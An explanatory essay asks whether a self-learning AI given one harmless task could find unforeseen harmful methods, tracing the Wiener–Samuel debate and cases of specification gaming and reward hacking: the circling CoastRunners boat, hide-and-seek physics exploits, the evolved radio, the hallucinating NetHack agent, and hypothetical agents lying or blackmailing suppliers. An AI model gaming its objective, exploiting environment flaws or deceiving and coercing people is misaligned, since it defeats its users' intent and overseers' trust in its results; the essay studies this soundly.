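# Could a self-learning AI given a single task find creative and harmful ways to do it?

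## What the question asks

A self-learning system is a computer program that improves its behaviour from feedback or experience. Its designers decide what counts as success and leave the program to work out its own strategy. Some checkers programs worked this way in the 1950s, and the AI agents that now write software and handle email do too, with far wider abilities. The question is whether such a system, given one harmless task, could find methods that nobody foresaw and that hurt people, including lies and threats. Scientists were already arguing about a version of this question in 1960.

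### Learning from reward

Most of the systems in question learn at least partly by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely next time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a household robot that has to put away a mug. The robot receives positive rewards for actions that bring it closer to its goal, such as placing the mug in the sink, and negative rewards for failures, such as breaking the mug.

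Suppose a robot gets 10 points for putting a mug in the sink, loses 10 if the mug breaks, and loses 0.1 for every second of work. Early in training it moves mostly at random. On one attempt it lifts the mug, carries it over and sets it down, which takes 30 seconds and scores 10 − 3 = 7. On another it happens to shove the mug along the counter and over the edge into the sink. The mug doesn't break, and the attempt takes 10 seconds and scores 10 − 1 = 9. Training then pushes the policy towards shoving. Even if one shove in twenty breaks the mug, shoving scores an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 1 = 8, which is still higher than the 7 for careful carrying.

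After thousands of attempts, the robot shoves mugs reliably, although no engineer wrote an instruction to shove. If it knocks a wine glass in its way onto the floor, the score does not change, because the reward has no term for wine glasses.

Training maximises the total reward over the whole attempt, so a system can also learn to accept an early loss for a larger gain later, as a checkers player does when giving up a piece to win the game.

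### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is built differently. Developers first train a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values) to predict text, using vast amounts of text from the internet. Then they use reinforcement learning to teach it particular skills; Dharna and colleagues name mathematics and coding. Finally, somebody connects it to tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account and gives it an instruction in words, such as "find a cheaper supplier". The agent works through many steps, using the result of each to choose the next.

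A checkers program has only checkers to draw on. A language model is trained on text that includes ransom notes, con tricks and hacking manuals, along with a great deal of writing on why such things are wrong. An agent built on one therefore doesn't need thousands of failed attempts to come up with the idea of making a threat. It also has a much wider range of actions. A checkers program can only make legal moves, while an agent with an email account can write almost anything to almost anyone.

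The task also takes a different form. The robot's task is the reward itself, whereas the agent was rewarded earlier, while training on other tasks, and is then given its task in a sentence. Usually the agent isn't scored while it looks for the supplier. Whether it pursues the task at the expense of everything else or treats it as a request from a person who also cares about other things depends on its training, and nobody can tell from the instruction which it will do.

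### The words of the question

"Self-learning" covers systems that keep learning during the job and systems that no longer change by then, since the way those work also came from training rather than a designer's plan. The "assignment" is the task as the system receives it, either as a score to maximise or as an instruction in words. It has to be harmless in itself, so a request to break into someone's server is outside the question. "Intent" means what the person who gave the assignment wanted, including limits they didn't state. For example, someone who asks a robot to put a mug in the sink also wants it not to break the glasses, but is unlikely to say so.

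"Creative" here means effective and unforeseen by the designers. David Silver of the AI company DeepMind used the word in a similar sense, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, to describe a famous move by the company's Go program. Human players had neither known of the idea behind the move nor anticipated it. A creative method in this sense need not involve inspiration or inner experience, and it need not be new to the world. Extortion is thousands of years old, but an agent that resorted to it while looking for a cheaper supplier would be creative if its designers had not foreseen it. Once people know about a method, the next system to use it is no longer being creative in this sense, but the method is just as harmful to the victim.

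A workable standard for "harmful" is damage to interests that law and custom already protect, such as life, health, property, privacy, and the freedom to make decisions without lies or threats. The victim may be the person who assigned the task, someone the system deals with along the way, or a bystander. Disadvantage alone is not enough. A person who loses to a checkers program has no grievance, nor does a supplier who loses a contract to a cheaper rival. Some cases, such as hard bargaining and flattery, will remain borderline, and reasonable people will judge them differently.

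None of this assumes malice, since the robot in the example can break glass without having any feelings about it. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in machines and living things, took the same view of the larger danger. When the interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand, Wiener answered that the danger definitely existed and was essentially "intellectual laziness" on the part of people.

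### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener had made his case at length in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by rejecting the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was the checkers-playing machines at IBM. The simplest game-playing machines evaluate positions by a fixed formula, but a learning machine also reviews the record of past games and changes the formula's weights to those that best fit with winning. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat the person who had programmed them, and their tactics might be "quite unforeseen".

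Surprise alone does no damage, so Wiener's argument also depended on other factors, one of which was speed. A person can correct a machine only if information about its course arrives in time, and a fast machine may have finished before anyone understands its method. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal about where his limbs are. Likewise, an off switch is of little use if the operator does not know when to press it.

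The rest of Wiener's argument was about machines that follow instructions too literally. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production months earlier. In his military example, a machine learns from war games. If the rules for victory in the games do not match what the country actually wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but leads to the nation's destruction. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

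Arthur Samuel of IBM published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He had written a self-learning checkers program of the kind Wiener was using as evidence. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intention it seems to have is either the programmer's own or a "subsidiary" one, which follows from the programmer's by rules that the programmer also specified. The machine cannot act until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel held that believing otherwise means believing in magic or regarding the human will as an illusion.

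The two men disagreed less about the facts than this suggests. Samuel himself had reported in the *IBM Journal* of July 1959 that his program learned to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The program scored each position with a weighted sum of these features, but he had not given it their correct weights or even their correct signs. He fixed only one sign by hand, so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. With that sign reversed, Samuel noted, the program plays "give-away" checkers, and learning can only make it better at giving its pieces away.

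That is Wiener's worry in miniature. Samuel could fairly answer that the fault would lie in the instruction, since he described the sign as one of the instructions that define the task. But a result can follow from an instruction without anyone having foreseen it. His "subsidiary intentions" are just where the trouble would sit, because a programmer can specify a goal, specify the rules for deriving further goals from it, and still be appalled by what follows. (Later writers call such derived goals instrumental.)

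Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments sent to a colleague nearly two decades later, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fears as almost paranoid and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's earlier view that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. The 1960 article does not seem to contradict that view, since a badly chosen purpose is a human shortcoming. Much of the quarrel was about blame, which does not affect whether the bottles pile up.

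Samuel had better reason to be calm about the machines of his day. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his checkers program's one celebrated victory, in 1962, was over a player who claimed to be a master but whose tournament results never justified the claim. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. The program whose originality impressed Wiener was only a modest player, and the worst possible outcome was a lost game.

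His claim that a machine needs instruction in how to proceed has become less convincing, though. In the same year as Samuel's "neither a myth", Good (1962) observed that the cliché that computers do only what people program them to do was losing its force, now that they played draughts and proved elementary theorems. In 1959, Samuel had himself distinguished his method, a program organised to learn one specific thing, from the "Neural-Net Approach", which uses reward and punishment to induce behaviour in a randomly connected network. He expected that approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but thought they were a long way off. Today's agents are much closer to that approach than to his checkers program. Their developers choose the data and the rewards, but don't specify how the agent should find a supplier.

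### Five premises

The case for answering "yes" rests on five premises.

1. Learning finds strategies that nobody planned.
2. Assignments omit part of the intent.
3. Some strategies that score well sacrifice or attack what the assignment omits.
4. Some of these strategies work by deceiving or coercing people.
5. Understanding the intent does not by itself stop the system.

Samuel's results support the first premise, at least for checkers. He also gave a reason to take the second seriously. One of his requirements for a good test problem was that its rules be definite and known, and he noted that games meet this requirement but many economically important problems do not. Outside games, somebody has to put the intent into words or numbers, and will leave things out.

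The third premise is more contestable because an omission can be harmless. Most of what an assignment leaves out has no bearing on the task, and a good strategy may leave it untouched. The premise depends on cases where the omitted thing is in the way, like the wine glass, or where following the assignment literally defeats its purpose (specification gaming). "Attack" makes the stronger claim that damaging what people care about helps the system succeed, for instance because those people would otherwise interrupt it.

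The first three premises are enough for unforeseen harm. The fourth concerns harm that works through other people's decisions, either by giving them false beliefs or by coercion, which means getting them to comply by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Unlike a checkers program, an agent with an email account has the means to do either.

The fifth premise answers the objection that a system able to plan a blackmail could also work out that the person who wanted a cheaper supplier did not want that. It probably could, but a system may understand what someone wants and still act against it, as people often do. However, developers can train a model to act on what users mean, and the premise loses most of its force if that training works well enough, which logic alone cannot settle.

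### Four readings of "could"

Four of the five premises are about what some strategies do, what some assignments lack, or what understanding does not guarantee, and none of the five includes a frequency. So even if all five are true, they show only that harmful strategies can occur, and "can" covers claims of very different strength.

Possibility in principle is the weakest. A single coherent example establishes it, and for plain damage the mug and the glass will do.

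A second reading of the question is whether researchers have seen such behaviour in tests. How much a test shows depends on how hard the tester pushed the system towards the behaviour, for example by building a scenario in which a threat was the only promising option left. Dharna and colleagues mostly exclude staged demonstrations of behaviour such as blackmail from their collection and concentrate on surprises that came up during research on something else. Tests also have to distinguish whether a system can do something (ability) from how often it does it when it can (propensity).

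Harm seen in the world means that a real person or organisation outside the test has suffered. Such a case can't be dismissed as an artificial scenario, but it can be hard to interpret because outsiders may not know the exact instructions the system was given, and a person's misuse of a system can look much like the system's own strategy.

The strongest reading is that such an AI could cause catastrophic harm, meaning harm that affects very many people or can't be repaired. Any number of small incidents would not establish this. It also depends on how much such systems control, how capable they are, and whether anyone would notice and intervene in time. Wiener's argument about speed is relevant again to that last point. Someone can accept the other three readings and reject this one without contradiction.

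## How a learning system finds strategies nobody planned

Samuel's evidence for the first premise came from a single board game. Researchers have since seen learning systems find unplanned strategies in Go, poker, simulated playgrounds, electronic circuits and video games. The methods differ in detail, but they all repeat a simple cycle.

### Variation, feedback and selection

The robot learned to shove mugs because it varied its behaviour and training made higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Methods modelled on biological evolution do the same by copying the best candidates with small changes and discarding the rest. With either method, the next round builds on slightly better results.

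A learning system can find a long strategy much faster if each right step raises its score. Suppose a strategy has ten steps, and each step has ten options, only one of which is right. Guessing the whole sequence at once would take ten billion attempts on average. But if each right step raises the score by itself, the system can find the first step in about ten attempts, keep it and move on to the second. It then finds the whole strategy in about a hundred attempts, and nobody needs to have the finished strategy in mind. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says DeepMind's Go programs worked this way, stacking "micro discoveries" on top of one another millions of times.

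If the score doesn't change until all ten steps are in place, the system loses that saving and needs ten billion attempts again.

The strategies a search can try depend on its environment. Dharna and colleagues write that an agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented". In a board game this makes little difference, because the software blocks illegal moves. In a simulated room, however, a wall stops an agent only if the simulator's physics makes the wall solid.

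### Move 37 and the overbets

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo won the second game, in which its 37th move was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, and Go players learn from an early age to play it on the third or fourth line. Silver, who was in Seoul for the match, recalled that players thought the person operating the program might have made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the games to the staff fell silent, then tried to work out the reason for the move. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, remembered that people there were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would unfold.

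AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It discovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of variations that no human had played. Top players now study those variations.

The poker program Libratus discovered a use for bets far larger than human players usually make. Humans tend to size their bets relative to the pot, the money already on the table. With $100 in the pot, Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, would expect a bet of $25 to $100, or perhaps $150 from an adventurous player. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. An opponent with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes deciding whether to risk that much over a small pot. Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, even though its developers gave them a log every evening of all the hands it had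 held that day.

An unforeseen strategy may be one that experts have seen and dismissed. Strong poker players had ignored very large bets because weak players made them for no good reason. The poker program Libratus learned when these bets work, and professionals have since adopted them.

In both Go and poker, the designers had specified the rules and what counted as winning, but experts could not have supplied the strategy that won. The surprises were welcome because the rules cover nearly everything that matters in these games, so a strategy that wins within them is good play.

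### Breaking the physics of hide-and-seek

The rules of a simulated world are harder to get right. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at the AI company OpenAI in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The agents received no direct reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

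In an early version, the playground had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, grabbed a wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes and locking the boxes in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the fort walls. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. The researchers had expected this to be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool.

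After 380 million games in total, the seekers were dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box and riding the box to the fort. This worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was standing on the ground, and also let it hold on to an object beneath it. An agent that stood on a box, gripped it and pushed itself forward therefore took the box along. In the real world, this would be like trying to move a cart you are sitting in by pulling on your own collar. Each rule looked harmless, and nobody had considered what the two allowed together.

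The hiders found a flaw too. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, it went through the wall and out of the game. OpenAI said in its post about the experiment that it had not known its environment allowed some of the agents' strategies.

Competition drove much of this, because every new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. The amount and variety of training also mattered. Fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the playground less from game to game, and training never reached the locked ramps if they used too little experience for each policy update.

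### The evolved radio

A physical system is exposed to everything in the room, while a simulator contains only what its programmers put into it, including their mistakes. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally get the timing from a capacitor, a component that stores and releases charge. Layzell wanted to do without one, and used ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that a computer could set to connect them in different ways. The evolutionary algorithm proposed patterns of switch settings, and the computer tried each pattern on the real board and scored it.

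At first Layzell rewarded only circuits that oscillated. But randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to improve. He therefore rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, and also gave a bonus for a steady frequency near the target.

Out of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators that came within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signal was weak and its frequency changed rapidly. They were picking up and amplifying radio waves from the laboratory's computers rather than generating an oscillation themselves. The score was based on 20 samples taken over two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal was steady enough for that long. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance that a radio receiver's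 input needs.

Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some of the true oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their own wiring, and they stopped working when Layzell disconnected it.

Bird and Layzell knowingly accepted a weakness in their score, which gave credit for noise, but they did not foresee where the signal would come from. They argue that anyone who writes a simulation decides in advance which environmental influences can matter, because the simulation includes only those. On a real board, the search can use any physical property that affects the circuit.

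### What human knowledge adds

The hide-and-seek agents and the circuits started with no knowledge of the world and needed a huge number of attempts for each discovery. An experiment with NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster, shows what can happen when a system starts with some human knowledge. In one standard test for learning systems, the agent must find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent receives 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing before that, as in the ten-step problem with no credit for the first nine steps. No earlier method had made real progress on this test without demonstrations by human players.

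*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) filled the gap with a language model's general knowledge. The game displays short messages when something happens, such as a door opening or a monster dying. The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Meta's language model Llama 2 and asked which was preferable. They used the answers to train a second program that gives any message a numerical reward, then trained an agent on the sum of this reward and the task's own. The language model never played the game or suggested an action.

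Success rates rose from zero to about 30% in the 2023 paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues, who collected a firsthand account of the experiment. When the researchers looked at how the agent was playing, they found that it almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations in NetHack. A hallucinating player sees monsters in the shape of other characters. The agent would then find a monster and, instead of fighting it as usual, stay close without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. The software that judged the task checked only whether a character that looked like the Oracle was nearby, so it recorded a success.

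An agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the language model's knowledge had made the search more powerful and so exposed the agent that found the trick to rarer parts of the game. This is plausible because an agent must survive for a long time and win a fight before the trick earns any reward. On another NetHack task, agents that learned only from the language model's preferences lived longer and killed more monsters than those that learned from the game's score. But no experiment isolated the cause, so this explanation is still a guess.

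Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unacceptable behaviour together. The language model's preferences mostly matched how people play and made the agent competent, but they did not cover whether seeing an Oracle counts as finding one. The agent used its competence to do whatever increased the task reward.

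Human knowledge did not make the trick inevitable, however. When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model with almost no change in meaning, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the Oracle as intended. In another test, the researchers stopped counting success while the agent was hallucinating, and the method still performed well, though with a lower success rate. The agents could therefore learn the intended solution, but whether they did depended partly on seemingly minor differences in wording.

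### Is this creativity?

The premise doesn't depend on whether these results are creative. It requires only effective and unforeseen strategies, which search can produce, and a strategy can do harm without being original. A sceptic can accept all of the results and still deny that any is creative, on the grounds that the programs only tried combinations and kept what scored well, and that a language model only recombines what people have already written. Silver disagrees and regards the accumulation of small discoveries as a creative process in itself.

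A more serious version of the objection, made by some researchers, is that a trained model can only interpolate, or fill in between the examples it has learned from. If so, methods far from anything in the training data would be out of reach, and designers would have less to worry about. Dharna and colleagues answer that their cases show the opposite, at least for systems that learn from reward. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for this, since it found openings that people had never played.

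For language models, the most relevant case in their collection is FunSearch, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes and modifies short programs and an automatic check scores the results. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, an old mathematical question about how many points can be chosen from a high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch found solutions that nobody had known. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in its code and told it to search only for symmetric solutions, which led to the biggest improvement in the best known lower bound in 20 years. Alex Novikov, a member of the team, said that the language models they used were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the field. He attributed the creativity to step-by-step improvement of the code. Even if the language model was only recombining, selecting among its results with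 a reliable score was enough to produce new mathematical results.

A program that recombines known parts can surprise even the expert who chose them. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory components and kept useful combinations as new components. He wanted it to produce complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles of light. The program found an arrangement with ten dimensions of entanglement, although Krenn had thought nine was the absolute limit with the parts he had allowed. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had never come across. Designers can't guard against methods that don't occur to them, even methods already known in their field. In another case, a learning program given no human examples rediscovered a strategy that game theorists call extortion.

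A better sceptical argument is that an agent at work gets far fewer attempts than one in training. Simulated games are easy to repeat, and losing a hundred million of them does no harm. An agent looking for a cheaper supplier can't make 380 million enquiries, and it usually gets no score after each one. The experiments in this section all used attempts that were easy to repeat and scored automatically, so they are strong evidence about what training can find but weaker evidence about what a trained system will invent at work, where it has to rely on what it has already learned. The NetHack result suggests that knowledge from another source can make up for some of the missing attempts, but that agent still trained for a long time in the game itself.

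### How often does this happen?

The existence of such strategies is enough to support the first premise. Dharna and colleagues make the stronger claim that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their evidence is 26 cases, including Move 37 and a racing boat that scored points by going in circles.

They gathered the cases through an open call to their professional networks and on social media. It asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe. They also wrote directly to researchers they thought might have a good story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. By their count, 16 of the 26 accounts are new and 10 come from papers, interviews and other public sources.

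Most such stories used to circulate by word of mouth. Many of the accounts collected here come from the people who did the work, so they are good evidence of what happened in particular experiments. They can't show how often surprises occur, because contributors were asked for surprising cases and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned.

An earlier collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), has the same limitation. It gathered anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms and concluded from their number and diversity that surprise is common in the field. That may be true, but a collection can't establish it, because even if only one in 500 experiments surprised researchers, 100,000 experiments would produce 200 anecdotes.

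Very different methods have produced similar tricks. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without its feet touching the ground. Years later, a method based on reinforcement learning produced a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips and hardly used its feet. This suggests that the tendency comes from searching for whatever satisfies a criterion, rather than from one particular algorithm.

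Calculating how often surprising strategies appear would require the number of attempts as well as the number of surprises. Of the experiments described here, Bird and Layzell's comes closest to providing both. Half of their runs produced the oscillator they wanted, but they did not report how many of the other circuits were radios.

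## How an assignment can be met and its purpose missed

Layzell's radios scored well as oscillators because his score measured the output signal but not its source. The second premise is that assignments generally omit part of the intent in this way. A system that succeeds because of such an omission is engaged in specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A robot that leaves the mug on the counter is not engaged in specification gaming, because it fails the assignment as well as the intent.

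Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between what a designer wants, what the designer writes down and what the system does. In their example, the designer wants a robot to move a mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might write a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place, but has no penalty for breaking the mug.

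Animals do this too. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that was given fish for bringing litter to its handler. It began storing litter in a corner of its pool and tearing off small pieces, and it got another fish for each one.

### Flawed scores

Dharna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to two overlapping causes: a score that rewards the wrong thing, and an environment that fails to enforce some of the designer's limits.

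The best-known example of a flawed score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress round the course. OpenAI used these points as the reward for training an agent, assuming they would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit each one just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

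Nobody could have found this flaw by reading the scoring rule alone. Giving points for targets along a course is a sensible way to reward following it, as long as the targets don't reappear. Dharna and colleagues think a slightly different layout, or a track without a lagoon, would probably have prevented the circling.

Designers also introduce flaws while trying to make a task learnable. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and put it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack bricks. So they added rewards for partial progress (reward shaping), giving 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. They counted a brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above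 the table, assuming it could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

In one version, Popov and colleagues calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected it by flipping the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. In another version, the arm didn't stack the bricks because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues still managed to train policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

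A reward for partial progress also had an unintended effect in StarCraft II, a video game about armies. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of small battles in the game to test how well agents cooperate, and rewarded the agents for damaging enemies' health or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that recover over time. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents put off killing Protoss units they could have killed, let their shields recover and then damaged them again. Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 100 of shield, and the agents earn a point for every point of damage. Killing it straight away earns 200 points, while letting the shield recover fully five times before the kill earns 700.

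Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. It is usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among people playing CoastRunners normally, those who hit more targets have probably also gone further round the course, so the score is a fair measure of their racing. A search for the highest score also covers unusual ways of playing, and it favours those that score highly without racing well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

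Often there is no obviously better measure. In NetHack, the dungeon game with the hallucinating agent, the real goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed too rarely to learn from it, so developers commonly train them on the game's points instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

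### Limits that nobody enforced

A score can also measure the right thing while a flaw in the environment lets agents raise it without learning the task. When Samvelyan's team trained StarCraft agents without the extra rewards for partial progress, the agents' results improved steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, a member of the team, recalled that when they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at the game, then took over.

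The researchers wanted the agents to win by doing the fighting themselves. The reward was for winning, and nothing in the software required the agents to fight. Samvelyan and colleagues changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer stepped in. If they had instead deducted points for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a flawed score, so which of the two sources a case falls under depends partly on how the researchers choose to fix it.

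Rudner and Toner mention a noughts-and-crosses program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. The rules of the game don't forbid this, because whoever wrote them had no reason to think of it. Krakovna and colleagues expect the same difficulty outside games. The designer of a system for directing road traffic might unconsciously assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a sufficiently capable system might find one.

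### Mistakes, surprises, tampering and wrong goals

Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), a list she compiled from several earlier collections, uses "specification gaming" only for clear hacks, not for solutions that are merely poor. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether more training would fix the problem. A robot with a clumsy grip loses points whenever it drops a mug, so it should drop fewer with practice. The circling boat would only get better at circling, because circling earns it points.

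Gaming is harder to separate from a welcome surprise. AlphaGo's 37th move and the flipped Lego brick both came from a search for whatever scored well, and one is brilliant and the other useless only because of what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to divide it. Exploiting the same loophole can be a success in an experiment that tests how well a learning algorithm raises a score, and a failure when somebody wants the bricks stacked.

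Tampering means interfering with whatever produces the reward, such as a sensor or the computer memory that stores the score. The boat earned its points under the game's own rules, so it did not tamper. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward could in principle penalise it like any other act. The line is less clear when the reward depends on people. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that gives good directions but also nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Its users would be more satisfied, but partly because the system had changed what they wanted.

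In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Suppose a robot is trained to carry mugs to the sink, and the sink is under the window in every training kitchen. A robot that learned to carry mugs to the window instead would earn the same reward. In a kitchen with the sink on the opposite wall, it would competently carry the mug to the window and put it on the sill, or drop it if there was no sill. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites work by Lauro Langosco and colleagues on agents like this, which earn high rewards in training but pursue unintended objectives once in use. Changing the reward would not help, because it is already correct, but training the robot in more varied kitchens would.

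The distinction is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because its rewards came from earlier tasks. If the agent lies to a supplier, an outsider often can't tell whether some earlier reward favoured lying or whether the rewards were good and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

### Two hard cases

The definition compares behaviour with the designer's intent, so it is hard to apply when the designer hadn't settled on one. The simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips came from an experiment by Sumeet Batra and colleagues. Such experiments normally end an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low, but Batra's team removed that rule to see what would happen. They were searching for many different ways of moving, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed that a value of zero was impossible. The humanoid fell over at once and slid, which brought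 the value close to zero for both feet.

Dharna and colleagues classify this as exploitation of a weak environment. That is right if Batra's team wanted the humanoid to walk. But the team had removed the rule against falling over because they were curious about what the humanoid would do without it, and they had asked for variety. If they wanted new ways of moving, the humanoid did as they wished, and the result was a discovery. The definition doesn't settle which reading is correct, because applying it requires already knowing the intent. The same problem will arise whenever an employer sees a method they hadn't thought about and has to decide whether they approve of it.

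The other hard case is easy to classify, but it hurt nobody. Peter Whidden was training an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To get it to explore, he rewarded it for every screen that looked different enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the first room quickly, then stopped in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. The animations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could get more reward by staying there than by going on to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

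This is specification gaming because the agent collected the reward for exploring without exploring. The only harm was that Whidden lost some time. The definition doesn't require harm, so showing that a system games its assignments doesn't show that it is dangerous.

### When a proxy can be hacked

The examples leave open whether a more careful designer could have avoided the trouble. To make the question precise, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and the true reward "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the average total proxy reward while lowering the average total true reward.

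One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so cleaning each one is worth 1 point. Proxy A gives a point only for the attic, and proxy B gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom.

| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
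| All three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Proxy A is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. An omission can be safe, however. Proxy B also leaves out a room, but no switch between these policies, or between any other choices of rooms, raises B and lowers the true reward.

Whether a proxy is safe can depend on small differences in what the owner values. Suppose the proxy gives one point for each room cleaned. If the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 points and cleaning the kitchen earns only 1, even though the owner would prefer the clean kitchen (3 against 2.5).

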